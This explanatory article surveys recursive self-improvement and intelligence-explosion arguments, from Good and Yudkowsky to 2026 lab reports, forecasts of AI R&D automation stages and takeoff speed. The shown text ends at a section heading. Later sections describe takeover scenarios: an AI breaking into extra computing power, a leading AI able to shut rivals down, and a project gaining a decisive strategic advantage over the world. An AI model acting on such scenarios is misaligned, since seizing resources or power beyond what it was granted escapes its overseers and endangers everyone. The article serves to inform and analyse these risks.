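# Recursive self-improvement in AI: what it means, its expected stages, who would share in it and how fast it could go

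## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps make a better AI system, which is then better at making the next one. The idea dates from the early 1960s but remained largely theoretical until the mid-2020s, when companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind began to use their own AI systems to write software and run experiments for the next ones.

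An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up with each round and produces a very large gain in a short time. Some researchers expect an explosion inside a single project. Others expect gradual gains spread over many developers, or a loop that soon runs into limits. Some of their disagreement arises because they often use the term "recursive self-improvement" for different processes.

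### How developers build a model

The systems in question are mostly large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. A model's abilities depend on its weights, a huge set of numbers that a training program adjusts little by little until the model performs well. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide the work of making a model into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). AI can take part in both, though not equally.

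Researchers start by proposing a change, such as a new arrangement of the network or another way of choosing training examples, and testing it on small models before they spend money on a large one. AI agents can now do much of this. An agent is a model that repeatedly checks the state of a task and takes an action until the task is done. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents designed every experiment to test whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Favaro and Clark regard that kind of choice as the main remaining human advantage. They call it research taste, meaning judgment about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

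Code comes next. It includes the training program, the software that spreads the work over thousands of chips, and the tools that record what happened. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, while engineers directed and reviewed the work.

Developers also need data. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes the usual training sequence. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text that people wrote. In later stages, it learns to follow instructions and practises tasks on which the training program rewards success, a method known as reinforcement learning. These later stages rely heavily on artificial tasks and carefully selected data, and over the past year they have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. A model can invent tasks, write sample answers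 and grade attempts for these stages, so AI output becomes training material for other AI.

The training run itself is mostly machine time, and AI helps mainly by finding faults. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the work would normally take two to three days.

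Developers then evaluate the model. They test it on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with fixed scoring, and look for dangerous or unwanted behavior. Here too, a model can write the tests or judge the results. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses the word "evaluator" for anything that scores the quality of a piece of work, whether a proof checker, a set of software tests or a human rater. Every improvement loop needs an evaluator to determine what counts as better.

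Last, the company decides whether to release the model, a decision people still make. At first it may let only its own staff use the model, which is called internal deployment. By this time the weights are frozen, and the company surrounds the model with a scaffold, ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. This stage can also close the loop, because the staff now use the new model to start work on its successor.

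### From Good's machine to a wider loop

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

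Good also explained why machines would not stop at the human level. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to construct human brains by the usual method. Good answered that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. His argument lacks any reason to think that each design will come as easily as the one before. If better machines are also much harder to design, the explosion may not follow even if the first step is sound.

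Good wrote mainly about machines that design other machines. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later made the best-known case for a fast intelligence explosion, described a single program that redesigns itself. In a mailing-list message headed *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its overall design. In his account, the AI uses each gain in intelligence to redesign itself again, until it either reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create new infrastructure through nanotechnology. His definition does not exclude human help, but a later glossary entry on the forum LessWrong, *Seed AI*, adds the condition that the AI rewrites itself without human intervention.

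According to the history in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky defined recursive self-improvement in the 2000s as self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance at some task. That condition is still the most important part of the definition. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the idea its strictest mathematical form in the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial.

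The idea of seed AI fits present models poorly. Their abilities lie in their weights, which neither people nor models can yet read and revise as a programmer revises a program. A model can instead rewrite its scaffold, or the code that will train another model. Anthropic's definition fits this situation better. Favaro and Clark use "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. They add that Anthropic has not reached that point and that it is not inevitable. They separately describe a future in which AI does most of the development while people set the research directions and judge the results. Efficiency gains would compound in that future too, but it would fall short of what they call full recursive self-improvement.

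Genewein and colleagues define recursive self-improvement more broadly, as any process in which AI assists AI research and development, the research yields better AI, and the better AI assists research still more. In the narrowest version, AI helps by producing better code and designs, including chip designs. They add two other routes, one of which is data. Anything a system produces that saves later effort, such as a proof, a software tool or a worked solution, can help train the next generation. Their example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own play while its design stayed fixed.

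The other route is cooperation. AI systems that specialize and divide their work use fewer resources, and the group can use the savings to grow and specialize further. Genewein and colleagues are unsure how much this will matter, because today's groups of agents often gain from working in parallel rather than from specializing. They also distinguish fully autonomous self-improvement from weak loops that involve people, which they consider "arguably already at play". Their examples include programs that search for better network designs and AI tools that help engineers design hardware.

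### Three processes under one name

These definitions cover three different processes. In the first, a system edits itself. For example, an agent might write itself a new tool or change how it stores its memories, then do its next task with that change in place. The weights usually stay the same, and a round of changes may take minutes.

In the second, a system builds a successor. The old model stays the same, and the improvement is in a separate model with new weights. Each round includes a training run, so it takes far more time and computing power than a scaffold edit, but it can change much more.

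The third process takes place in a company or in the economy as a whole. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes leading companies using their own AI systems to speed up research, with each generation helping to build the next. People take part at many points in this loop, and no single AI system needs to understand or direct it. Good's paper already touched on all three processes. Good imagined a machine that designs better machines and one that improves itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment, and expected that until ultraintelligence arrived, people and machines working closely together would do the best intellectual work.

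In much of the public argument of 2026, people switched between these processes without saying so. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, told TIME that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" was already "a present phenomenon", as Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reported. Anthropic's essay put it in the future. Both can be right, since Hubinger meant the company-level loop and the essay meant an autonomous one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also used the broad sense in 2025. Fortune (2025) explained that he was referring to researchers using AI to develop more capable AI, not to fully automated self-improvement. Yet Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, defined the term for Axios readers as an AI model's ability to build better versions of itself "without human guidance". The same article reported that OpenAI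 had largely automated the training of new experimental models, but the AI systems ran experiments under human direction, so this work falls outside the article's own definition.

Critics complained that the term had become as loosely defined as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which roughly means an AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do, but which forecasters define in many ways. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that OpenAI said it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement, while many observers objected that coding agents carrying out engineers' requests are a long way from agents that run the whole enterprise. In a blog post titled *Recursive Self-Improvement*, the software consultant Heusser (2026) accused the AI companies of subtly changing the definition. The complaint has some force, but the wide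 meaning is not simply a marketing invention, since researchers at Google DeepMind set it out and distinguished its weak and strong forms. The definition also has practical consequences. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, treats the line between routine AI development and true recursive self-improvement as part of deciding which systems need stronger safeguards.

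### What "self" and "recursive" require

In November 2026, Salvaggio (2026) asked the field "What, precisely, is the 'self'" in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Genewein and colleagues use the word in a purely structural sense, with no claim about minds or identity, and say that "recursive auto-improvement" would work as well. In this sense, the improver and the thing it improves must belong to the same chain. A program that edits its own code qualifies, and so does Claude when it works on the training of the next Claude. At the level of a company, the "self" is the whole research effort, including staff, and the word then adds little beyond the fact that AI developers use their own products.

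A procedure is recursive when it applies to its own results, so recursive self-improvement has to improve whatever produces the improvements. This requires three things: AI must contribute some gain, the gain must go into a later AI, and that gain must make the later AI better at producing further gains. AI that only helps with research meets the first condition and often the second, but the third needs separate evidence. A faster compiler, for example, helps programmers write many programs, including the next compiler, but nobody concludes from this that compilers improve themselves recursively.

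*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) makes the same distinction. Agents that make training cheaper improve their products but not the efficiency of the research process behind them, so further progress takes more and more human effort as the research gets harder. Improvement becomes recursive when the agents work on the research process itself. Wen (2026), in another survey titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, likewise holds that repeated optimization is not enough, because a gain must also strengthen the capacity for later gains. Wen finds that in limited settings existing systems have improved how they produce updates, but that the studies do not establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

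Some definitions require more than feedback alone. Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement* requires the system to improve its judging as well as its scores, so that later rounds face a harder test that is still independent of the agent. Chen and colleagues separate bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which it also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they consider belong to the bounded kind. A model that became much better at AI research and then built a still better researcher would not meet these stricter definitions if people still set the tests. A decade earlier, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had sorted such cases into levels of self-modification in a paper of definitions (Yampolskiy 2015).

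Even a loop that is recursive in every sense may not lead to explosive growth. A better AI researcher may face harder problems, because earlier rounds solved the easy ones. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the threshold for explosive growth at the point where a small gain in AI research ability raises research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty. Below that threshold, each model can be a better researcher than the last while the gains still shrink. The threshold depends on the whole research system and does not correspond to a particular level of intelligence.

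### A worked example: faster training code

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same exercise. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, but a faster version counts only if it passes the tests that the original passed. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 reached an average speedup of about 3 times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is and should not be read as a speedup of real training.

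As it stands, the exercise is not recursive self-improvement under any of the definitions, because people set the goal and the measure of success, and the faster code trains a small model that is not part of the Claude line. The rise from 3 to 52 shows that later models are better at the task, but human ideas, new data and more computing power could explain the improvement even if speedups found by earlier models contributed nothing.

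Suppose that engineers apply the skill to a real training run, and AI cuts the run from 100 days to 80. They spend the 20 days saved on further training, and the next model is better than it otherwise would have been. Genewein and colleagues could count this as a weak loop, because AI has improved AI. But if the new model is no better than the old one at finding speedups, the saving happens only once. The feedback condition holds if the extra training enables the new model to find a speedup its predecessor would have missed, even if engineers choose the task and approve every change. Anthropic's definition would still exclude this case, because it requires an AI to decide that training code is worth working on, carry out the training run and the tests, and produce the successor without people driving the process.

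| What happens | Yudkowsky's seed AI | Anthropic | Wen | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up test code and nobody uses the result | No | No | No | No |
| Engineers use AI's speedup to train the next model | No | No | Not by itself | Yes, as a weak loop |
| Thanks to that training, the next model finds better speedups | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI designs, trains and tests its successor on its own | Arguably | Yes | Only if the successor is better at the next round | Yes, if the successor advances research further |

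Several well-known company announcements belong in the second row. OpenAI said its model GPT-5.3-Codex had helped build itself, and Google DeepMind said one of its models had made its own training more efficient, as Transformer reported. To move either case to the third row, someone would have to show that the AI's contribution made the resulting model better at AI research, and by how much. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* notes that evaluations increasingly measure parts of the loop but do not yet identify that causal effect.

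## The stages researchers expect

Most researchers who expect AI to take over its own development expect this to happen gradually. They expect AI to take on coding first, then running experiments, and finally choosing which experiments are worth running. Published schemes divide this process into stages at different points. Some define a stage by how people at a company work, and others by a test that an AI system has to pass.

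### From chatbots to a closed loop

Anthropic bases its sequence on its own history. From 2021 to 2023, its staff wrote all the code and documents themselves. Between 2023 and 2025, they asked early chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the answers into a text editor. Coding agents that could edit whole files followed in 2025, and by mid-2026 agents could run code and hand hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, "closing the loop", which Anthropic dates only as "20XX", agents would build and train models themselves.

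The same essay compares Claude's progress with an engineer's career. A new employee fixes a fault that someone else has described, such as a broken export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude can now work out its own method for a loosely described problem, but it is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

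Each stage has also moved the bottleneck. Once Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code, human review began to limit the company's progress. Anthropic explains this by Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If coding takes half the time of a project, making it 100 times faster makes the project slightly less than twice as fast.

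Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, identified three stages from interviews with 25 researchers. In the research speedup stage, AI tools make every researcher more productive, but people oversee everything, which limits the pace. In the collaboration stage, AI completes parts of a research project on its own while people set the overall direction. In full loop automation, AI carries out complete research cycles. One professor predicted that "the human will become the bottleneck" at that point and that companies would try to remove people from the process.

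The first two stages are hard to tell apart. The examples of both come from the same company researcher, who expected a fivefold gain in coding speed in one and a three- to fivefold gain in the other. Because these estimates overlap, speed can't distinguish the stages. A better sign of collaboration is that AI finishes a sub-task without a person supervising each step.

### The AI 2027 ladder

The most exact definitions of these stages come from AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates AI research in 2027 and soon far surpasses people. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sets out the scenario's four milestones.

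The lowest stage is the superhuman coder. A company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, and each would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. People would still choose the experiments and interpret the results. A superhuman AI researcher would meet the same requirements for the best human researcher's whole job, including the parts that need research taste.

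A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the company's best researcher, on a logarithmic scale, as the best is above the median. If the best researcher's work were worth four times the median researcher's, the AI's would be worth sixteen times the best researcher's. An artificial superintelligence meets a similar standard on every cognitive task.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how much AI would speed up software progress at each milestone. Their multipliers are 5, 25, 250 and 2,000. At the first milestone, the superhuman coder, the project would make as much progress in one week as it would in five weeks without AI. They suppose that coding would become about 100 times faster, but the overall multiplier is much lower because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to discuss the results. They say they do not know the overall effect and that five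 is their best guess.

To estimate how long each step takes, they first estimate how long people alone would need with a fixed supply of chips, then divide that time by the multiplier. For the step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher, they guess 19 years of unaided human work, which a multiplier rising from 25 to 250 shortens to months. Their 80% range for the unaided work is 2.3 to 380 years, so the numbers are much less certain than the definitions of the stages.

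Researchers expect coding to come first because AI developers have a lot of human-written code to train models on and can test automatically whether a program works. It is harder to check whether an experiment was worth running.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the superhuman coder with a less demanding milestone, the Automated Coder, which does not have to be 30 times faster or more numerous. A company with an Automated Coder could remove all its human coders and progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a simpler test, which is whether the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The 2025 model also adds a milestone for general ability, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.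 Given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company, such an AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. The forecasters prefer milestones like this one to the vaguer term "AGI".

Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a five-level scale that researchers in China proposed in September 2026. The scale runs from levels where people lead development to levels where AI systems direct more of their own improvement.

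### The schemes side by side

The table shows how the three main schemes correspond. The match is approximate because Anthropic's stages describe working habits, while the AI 2027 milestones describe abilities.

| What AI does | Anthropic | Field and colleagues | Kokotajlo and Lifland | What people still do | What limits the pace | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing | People write everything | – | – | All coding and research | Researchers' time | Staff write their own code |
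| Writes short pieces of code | Chatbots | Research speedup | – | Check the pieces and fit them together | Human checking | Staff paste AI code into their files |
| Edits whole files | Coding agents | Research speedup | – | Set each task and review the result | Human oversight | Agents make complete changes to a codebase |
| Runs code and experiments for hours | Autonomous agents | Collaboration | – | Choose goals, judge results, review code | Review and research taste | AI completes research tasks that take a person days |
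| Does all the coding | – | Collaboration | Superhuman coder | Choose and interpret experiments | Research taste, computing power for experiments | The company would sooner lose its software engineers than its AI |
| Does the whole research job | Closing the loop | Full loop automation | Superhuman AI researcher | Oversee and verify | Computing power | Research goes as fast without human researchers |
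| Far surpasses the best researchers | – | – | Superintelligent AI researcher | Oversee, if they can follow the work | Computing power, harder problems | AI's choice of experiments beats the best researcher's by a wide margin |
| Far surpasses the best people at every cognitive task | – | – | Artificial superintelligence | Depends on what people let it do | Chips, energy, physical processes | The same margin in every profession |

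The people Field and colleagues interviewed suggested more concrete signs. One professor would watch for a model that writes 10,000 lines of code without an error, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a standard software library for training models. A researcher at a non-profit proposed an AI that trains a model with 7 billion weights almost entirely by itself, even if it does not succeed reliably. Both signs test execution, but a doctoral student's sign also tests ideas, because the AI must propose a new approach to the later stages of training and verify that it works on a model of about 30 billion weights.

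Several interviewees preferred to track a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can be, measured by the time a human would need, for the model to complete it with a stated reliability, usually 50%. One was waiting for a model to reach 40 hours. But METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, could say only that Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, which is near the upper limit of METR's tasks. Without longer tasks, nobody could confirm that a model had passed 40 hours.

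### Agreement up to autonomous developers

Seventeen of the 25 interviewees described much the same route, in which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently and eventually makes discoveries of its own. Their predictions diverged about what happens after AI systems become autonomous developers. Researchers at leading companies mostly believed that incremental improvements would be enough to automate AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new concepts. Sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, most often that computing power might run short. Only two people clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

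The interviews took place in August and September 2025, and the early part of the shared prediction has held up well since. Toner and colleagues' Georgetown report *When AI Builds AI* notes that some observers see AI's growing role in company research as evidence that full automation is on the way. This is weak evidence for full automation, because many of the sceptics also expected AI to take over much of the coding. Progress on the problems that the sceptics consider fundamental, such as finding research ideas that change the field, would be better evidence of which side is right.

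Anthropic describes a future in which the sequence stops before the last stage. More data and computing power may not give models the judgment that distinguishes a great researcher from a competent one. Developers would then need a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the network design that all leading models use. Shortages of chips or electricity could also halt progress. Anthropic considers this future unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving.

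### Whether the stages come in order

The order of the AI 2027 milestones follows partly from their definitions. A superhuman AI researcher must be able to do everything a superhuman coder can, so it cannot arrive first, but the two can arrive together. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher, which would happen if coding turned out to be the last skill AI needed.

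In the other 85% of cases, research taste comes later. They give a 55% chance that the missing skills mainly require new training tasks, such as managing a team of agents or predicting how an experiment will turn out. In the remaining 30%, the gap is a scientific problem. For example, current training methods may depend on clear right answers, which research rarely provides. They guess that people working without AI would need years, not decades, to solve that problem.

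Fifteen of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed likewise distinguished coming up with ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said the difficulty is validation, because AI can produce any number of ideas but someone has to recognize the good ones. The doctoral student added that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data.

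Anthropic has tested one part of research taste. Its researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions when a person took an unhelpful detour. They showed various models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the person's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, did better than the person 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. On 127 other moments when the person had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is informative, but the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because it comes only from moments when the person had gone wrong. Choosing the next step is also a smaller decision than choosing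 a research program.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks models often fail at this larger decision. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he argues that they rarely produce interesting hypotheses or research agendas. A researcher with an original idea may spend months refining it, winning over colleagues and persuading managers to provide computing power. Ball expects dividing scarce computing power among rival projects to be much harder to automate than coding, because it involves office politics as well as technical judgment.

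Ball then asks whether models need that kind of originality, since a brilliant researcher with many automated assistants could test far more variations of an idea than before. Anthropic similarly argues that if setting the direction is only a few percent of the work and Claude does the rest, each person can steer much more research. A company could therefore stay in the collaboration stage for years and still speed up considerably.

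The stages can also overlap. The research group Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. A company can be near the top of the scale for debugging and near the bottom for planning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applied Epoch's categories to the work of the company's coding agents. Between January and August 2026, the agents' output grew in every category, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of the total.

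This unevenness makes it hard to say when a company reaches a milestone. A forum comment in *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* points out that a superhuman coder must beat every research engineer at every engineering task, so the hardest task for AI determines the date. If AI gives little help with 1% of the workload, the whole process can become at most 100 times faster, although better choices of experiment could make up for some of the delay. A company may gain most of the benefit of a superhuman coder years before it formally has one, or wait a long time for the last few tasks. Ball doubts that AI research will be automated in one recognizable event.

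### From software to chips, factories and robots

All the stages so far concern the software loop, in which AI improves the training of the next model and the company runs that model on chips it already has. Kokotajlo and Lifland limit their forecast to this loop because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately. But training the model still takes time, and the existing chips limit how many experiments researchers can run.

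Genewein and colleagues list chip designs, manufacturing processes and robot bodies among the things AI could improve for its successors. In a chip-design loop, AI designs chips that perform more calculations per second or use less energy, and later AI systems run on them. Existing factories may be able to make the new chips, but engineers must first verify the design, have a factory produce samples, and test them. If they find a fault, they may have to repeat the process, whereas programmers can often fix a software fault the same day. The AI company then needs enough of the new chips to fill a data center.

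A full-industry loop would also include the factories that make chips, the machines inside them, the power plants that supply them, and eventually the robots that build and maintain everything else. AI would then increase the number of chips as well as their quality. A single round may include building a factory, connecting it to the electricity grid and waiting for specialized equipment, and some of these steps cannot start until others finish. Faster thinking can shorten the planning more than the construction.

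The wider loops could still change the outcome, because more and better chips would ease the main limit on software research. The AI Futures Project leaves automated chip research and production out of its model. Lifland, one of its forecasters, thinks they might make a substantial difference within even a year. Partly for that reason, he puts the chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under three years at 60%, compared with the model's 43%.

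Self-improvement is least developed in robots. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) sets out six levels, from L0 to L5, for self-improvement in machines that act in the physical world. It examined tests from seven systems, and five did not establish that improvement carried over from one task to another. Ball suggests that robots may also need large amounts of data on how people see and move, which automated AI researchers cannot collect by themselves. Anthropic is more optimistic and expects that robotics might follow quickly once AI can improve itself.

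The last stage would be an industry that no longer needs people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss a strict test for this, which is whether AI systems could keep increasing their own numbers if every human died. An AI could become the best AI researcher in the world and still fail this test. Cotra thinks systems that could pass it are nearly imminent, while Lee believes they may never exist. Much of their disagreement concerns robots and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that skilled workers have but seldom write down.

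### Where the leading laboratories stand

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI fit best in the table's fourth row, where AI runs code and experiments for hours while people choose the goals. Anthropic placed itself there in June. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set research priorities, choose which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

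OpenAI judged its own progress. Its agents still need help: over the preceding six months, a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. In March, Transformer reported that OpenAI's best model solved only 8% of a harder test set, made up of research and engineering problems that had held up work inside the company. OpenAI's definition of an intern covers well-defined tasks, so a system could qualify without being able to solve most problems of that kind.

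Neither company has shown that it has a superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that milestone to make software progress about five times faster. In August, Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The two measures differ, but the gap is large. The Automated Coder may be closer, since it does not require superhuman speed. Neither company has published the comparison needed to test this, between a project that has only AI coders and one that has only human coders.

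OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It wants this system to work under human supervision, so achieving the goal would not necessarily automate the full loop. OpenAI also says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

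## The case for a fast explosion inside one project

Some researchers think that once AI can do all of AI research, the remaining stages could take months or even days, and that the first project to get there could gain a lead nobody could close. How fast progress goes and who shares in the gains are separate questions, and the case for a single winner depends on a link between them.

### A process that improves itself

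In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this on a blog they shared. Hanson expected growth to spread across the whole economy, while Yudkowsky expected one AI to race ahead and gave his reasons in posts such as *Hard Takeoff* (2008). "Takeoff" is the usual name for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

Yudkowsky begins with natural selection, which improved the brains of human ancestors at a roughly steady or rising pace. Human brains then built up knowledge at a pace that was roughly exponential or faster. In both cases, the process producing the improvements stayed much the same. The intelligence of *Homo erectus* played no part in determining the next mutation, and people who invented computers could not use them to redesign their own brains. An AI that rewrites its own methods, however, could use each gain directly to find the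 next one.

He compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. At 10% a year for 50 years, an investor who spends the interest collects five times the original sum, while one who buys more bonds with it ends up with about 117 times the original sum. Without reinvestment, gains grow linearly as y = mt, where m is the rate of return and t is time. When gains are reinvested, their growth is proportional to y, so dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential y = e^(mt).

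Yudkowsky does not claim that AI would follow this curve. He expects self-improvement either to die out, because improvements stop leading to further ones, or to run away ("FOOM"). He considers growth at a pace people could comfortably follow unlikely because it would need diminishing returns of just the right strength. A reader objected that he could not call any course unlikely after saying that nobody could calculate the course of a takeoff. He replied that one can estimate how small a region of space an asteroid must pass through to hit Earth without knowing its exact path. That reply assumes that the range of moderate speeds is narrow, and he had no measurements to show it.

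Yudkowsky also expected sudden jumps. Suppose an AI runs on a thousand processors and improves so slowly that its current plans would take another fifty years. It then rents or breaks into 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if the extra hardware lets it find improvements only ten times faster, every later improvement to its code applies to all of that hardware. He expected the largest jump when an AI understood the theory of AI well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook.

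### Why short delays matter

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restates the problem in economic terms, asking how large the returns are when an AI uses its intelligence to improve its intelligence. He illustrates the answer with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. If k, the average number of new neutrons per neutron, is above 1, the reaction grows.

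Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay, and without them k would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of the reaction therefore depends on both how large the returns are and how soon they arrive.

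In Yudkowsky's analogy, k is the return on intelligence that an AI invests in itself. If k is below 1, self-improvement dies out. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, a view he attributes to Hanson. An explosion requires a k well above 1 and short delays, so an AI would prefer rewriting its code to waiting for a new chip factory. He points out that an investment growing 0.1% an hour is far better than one growing a hundredfold in a year. The hourly gain compounds to more than 6,000-fold over the year.

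Yudkowsky's main evidence that the returns are large is human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving brains did not become drastically harder. He also argues that human minds are poorly designed in many respects, and sees no reason why the difficulty should rise sharply just above the human level. This evidence is indirect because, as he accepts, what was easy for evolution may be hard for engineers. Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at everything, but Yudkowsky guesses that an explosion would start well before that point, because an AI would mainly need to be good at computer science.

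### Chimpanzees and countries

Even very fast growth might be shared. Yudkowsky argues that the country with the most knowledge does not keep pulling further ahead, even though knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, because knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already learned. Human ancestors, by contrast, left chimpanzees further and further behind because they did not share their genetic improvements with them.

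AI projects would resemble the human ancestors if only a few were in the lead, if they kept their research secret, and if their systems differed so much that an improvement to one did not work in another. The explosion would also have to begin with an algorithm that nobody else had. Under those conditions, a rival seven days behind could soon face an AI able to shut it down. If AI systems were similar and their owners could earn more by selling improvements than by keeping them to themselves, the rivals would stay close in capability.

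Yudkowsky leaned towards a single winner because he expected the returns to be large enough to outweigh everything else. In an example he calls implausible, a trick produces superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it. No rival is likely to find it in the same five seconds, and the finder would gain more by using it than by selling it for a billion dollars. But he conceded that open-source chess programs had improved faster because programmers shared their work, and said that Hanson's argument had made him take a shared takeoff more seriously.

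### How takeoff speed determines the lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom explicitly linked speed to concentration. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares AI progress to a train that is likely to "swoosh right by" the human level. He defines a slow takeoff as one lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a fast one as lasting minutes, hours or days. He considered a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. Hanson's 2014 review on Overcoming Bias quotes him as writing that an intelligence explosion "does encourage a winner-take-all dynamic".

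Bostrom calls a lead that nobody can overcome a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other advantages for complete world domination. According to Katja Grace's chapter summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), he found that leading projects in past technology races were usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A rival six months behind would reach each stage soon after the leader in a ten-year takeoff, but in a one-week takeoff the leader would finish before the rival began. Even when the two takeoffs overlap, the rival may be far weaker when the leader reaches superintelligence, because progress is fastest near the end.

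In Bostrom's account, a project's lead depends on how easily ideas spread and whether a government seizes the project, as well as on speed. In slides for a talk, Bostrom (2017) observed that openness narrows the gap between the leading developer and its rivals. Grace adds that a very capable AI might give nobody a decisive advantage if many organizations controlled copies of it. A company that sells its best model to everyone could have the best technology without gaining much power over its customers.

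### Millions of researchers on existing chips

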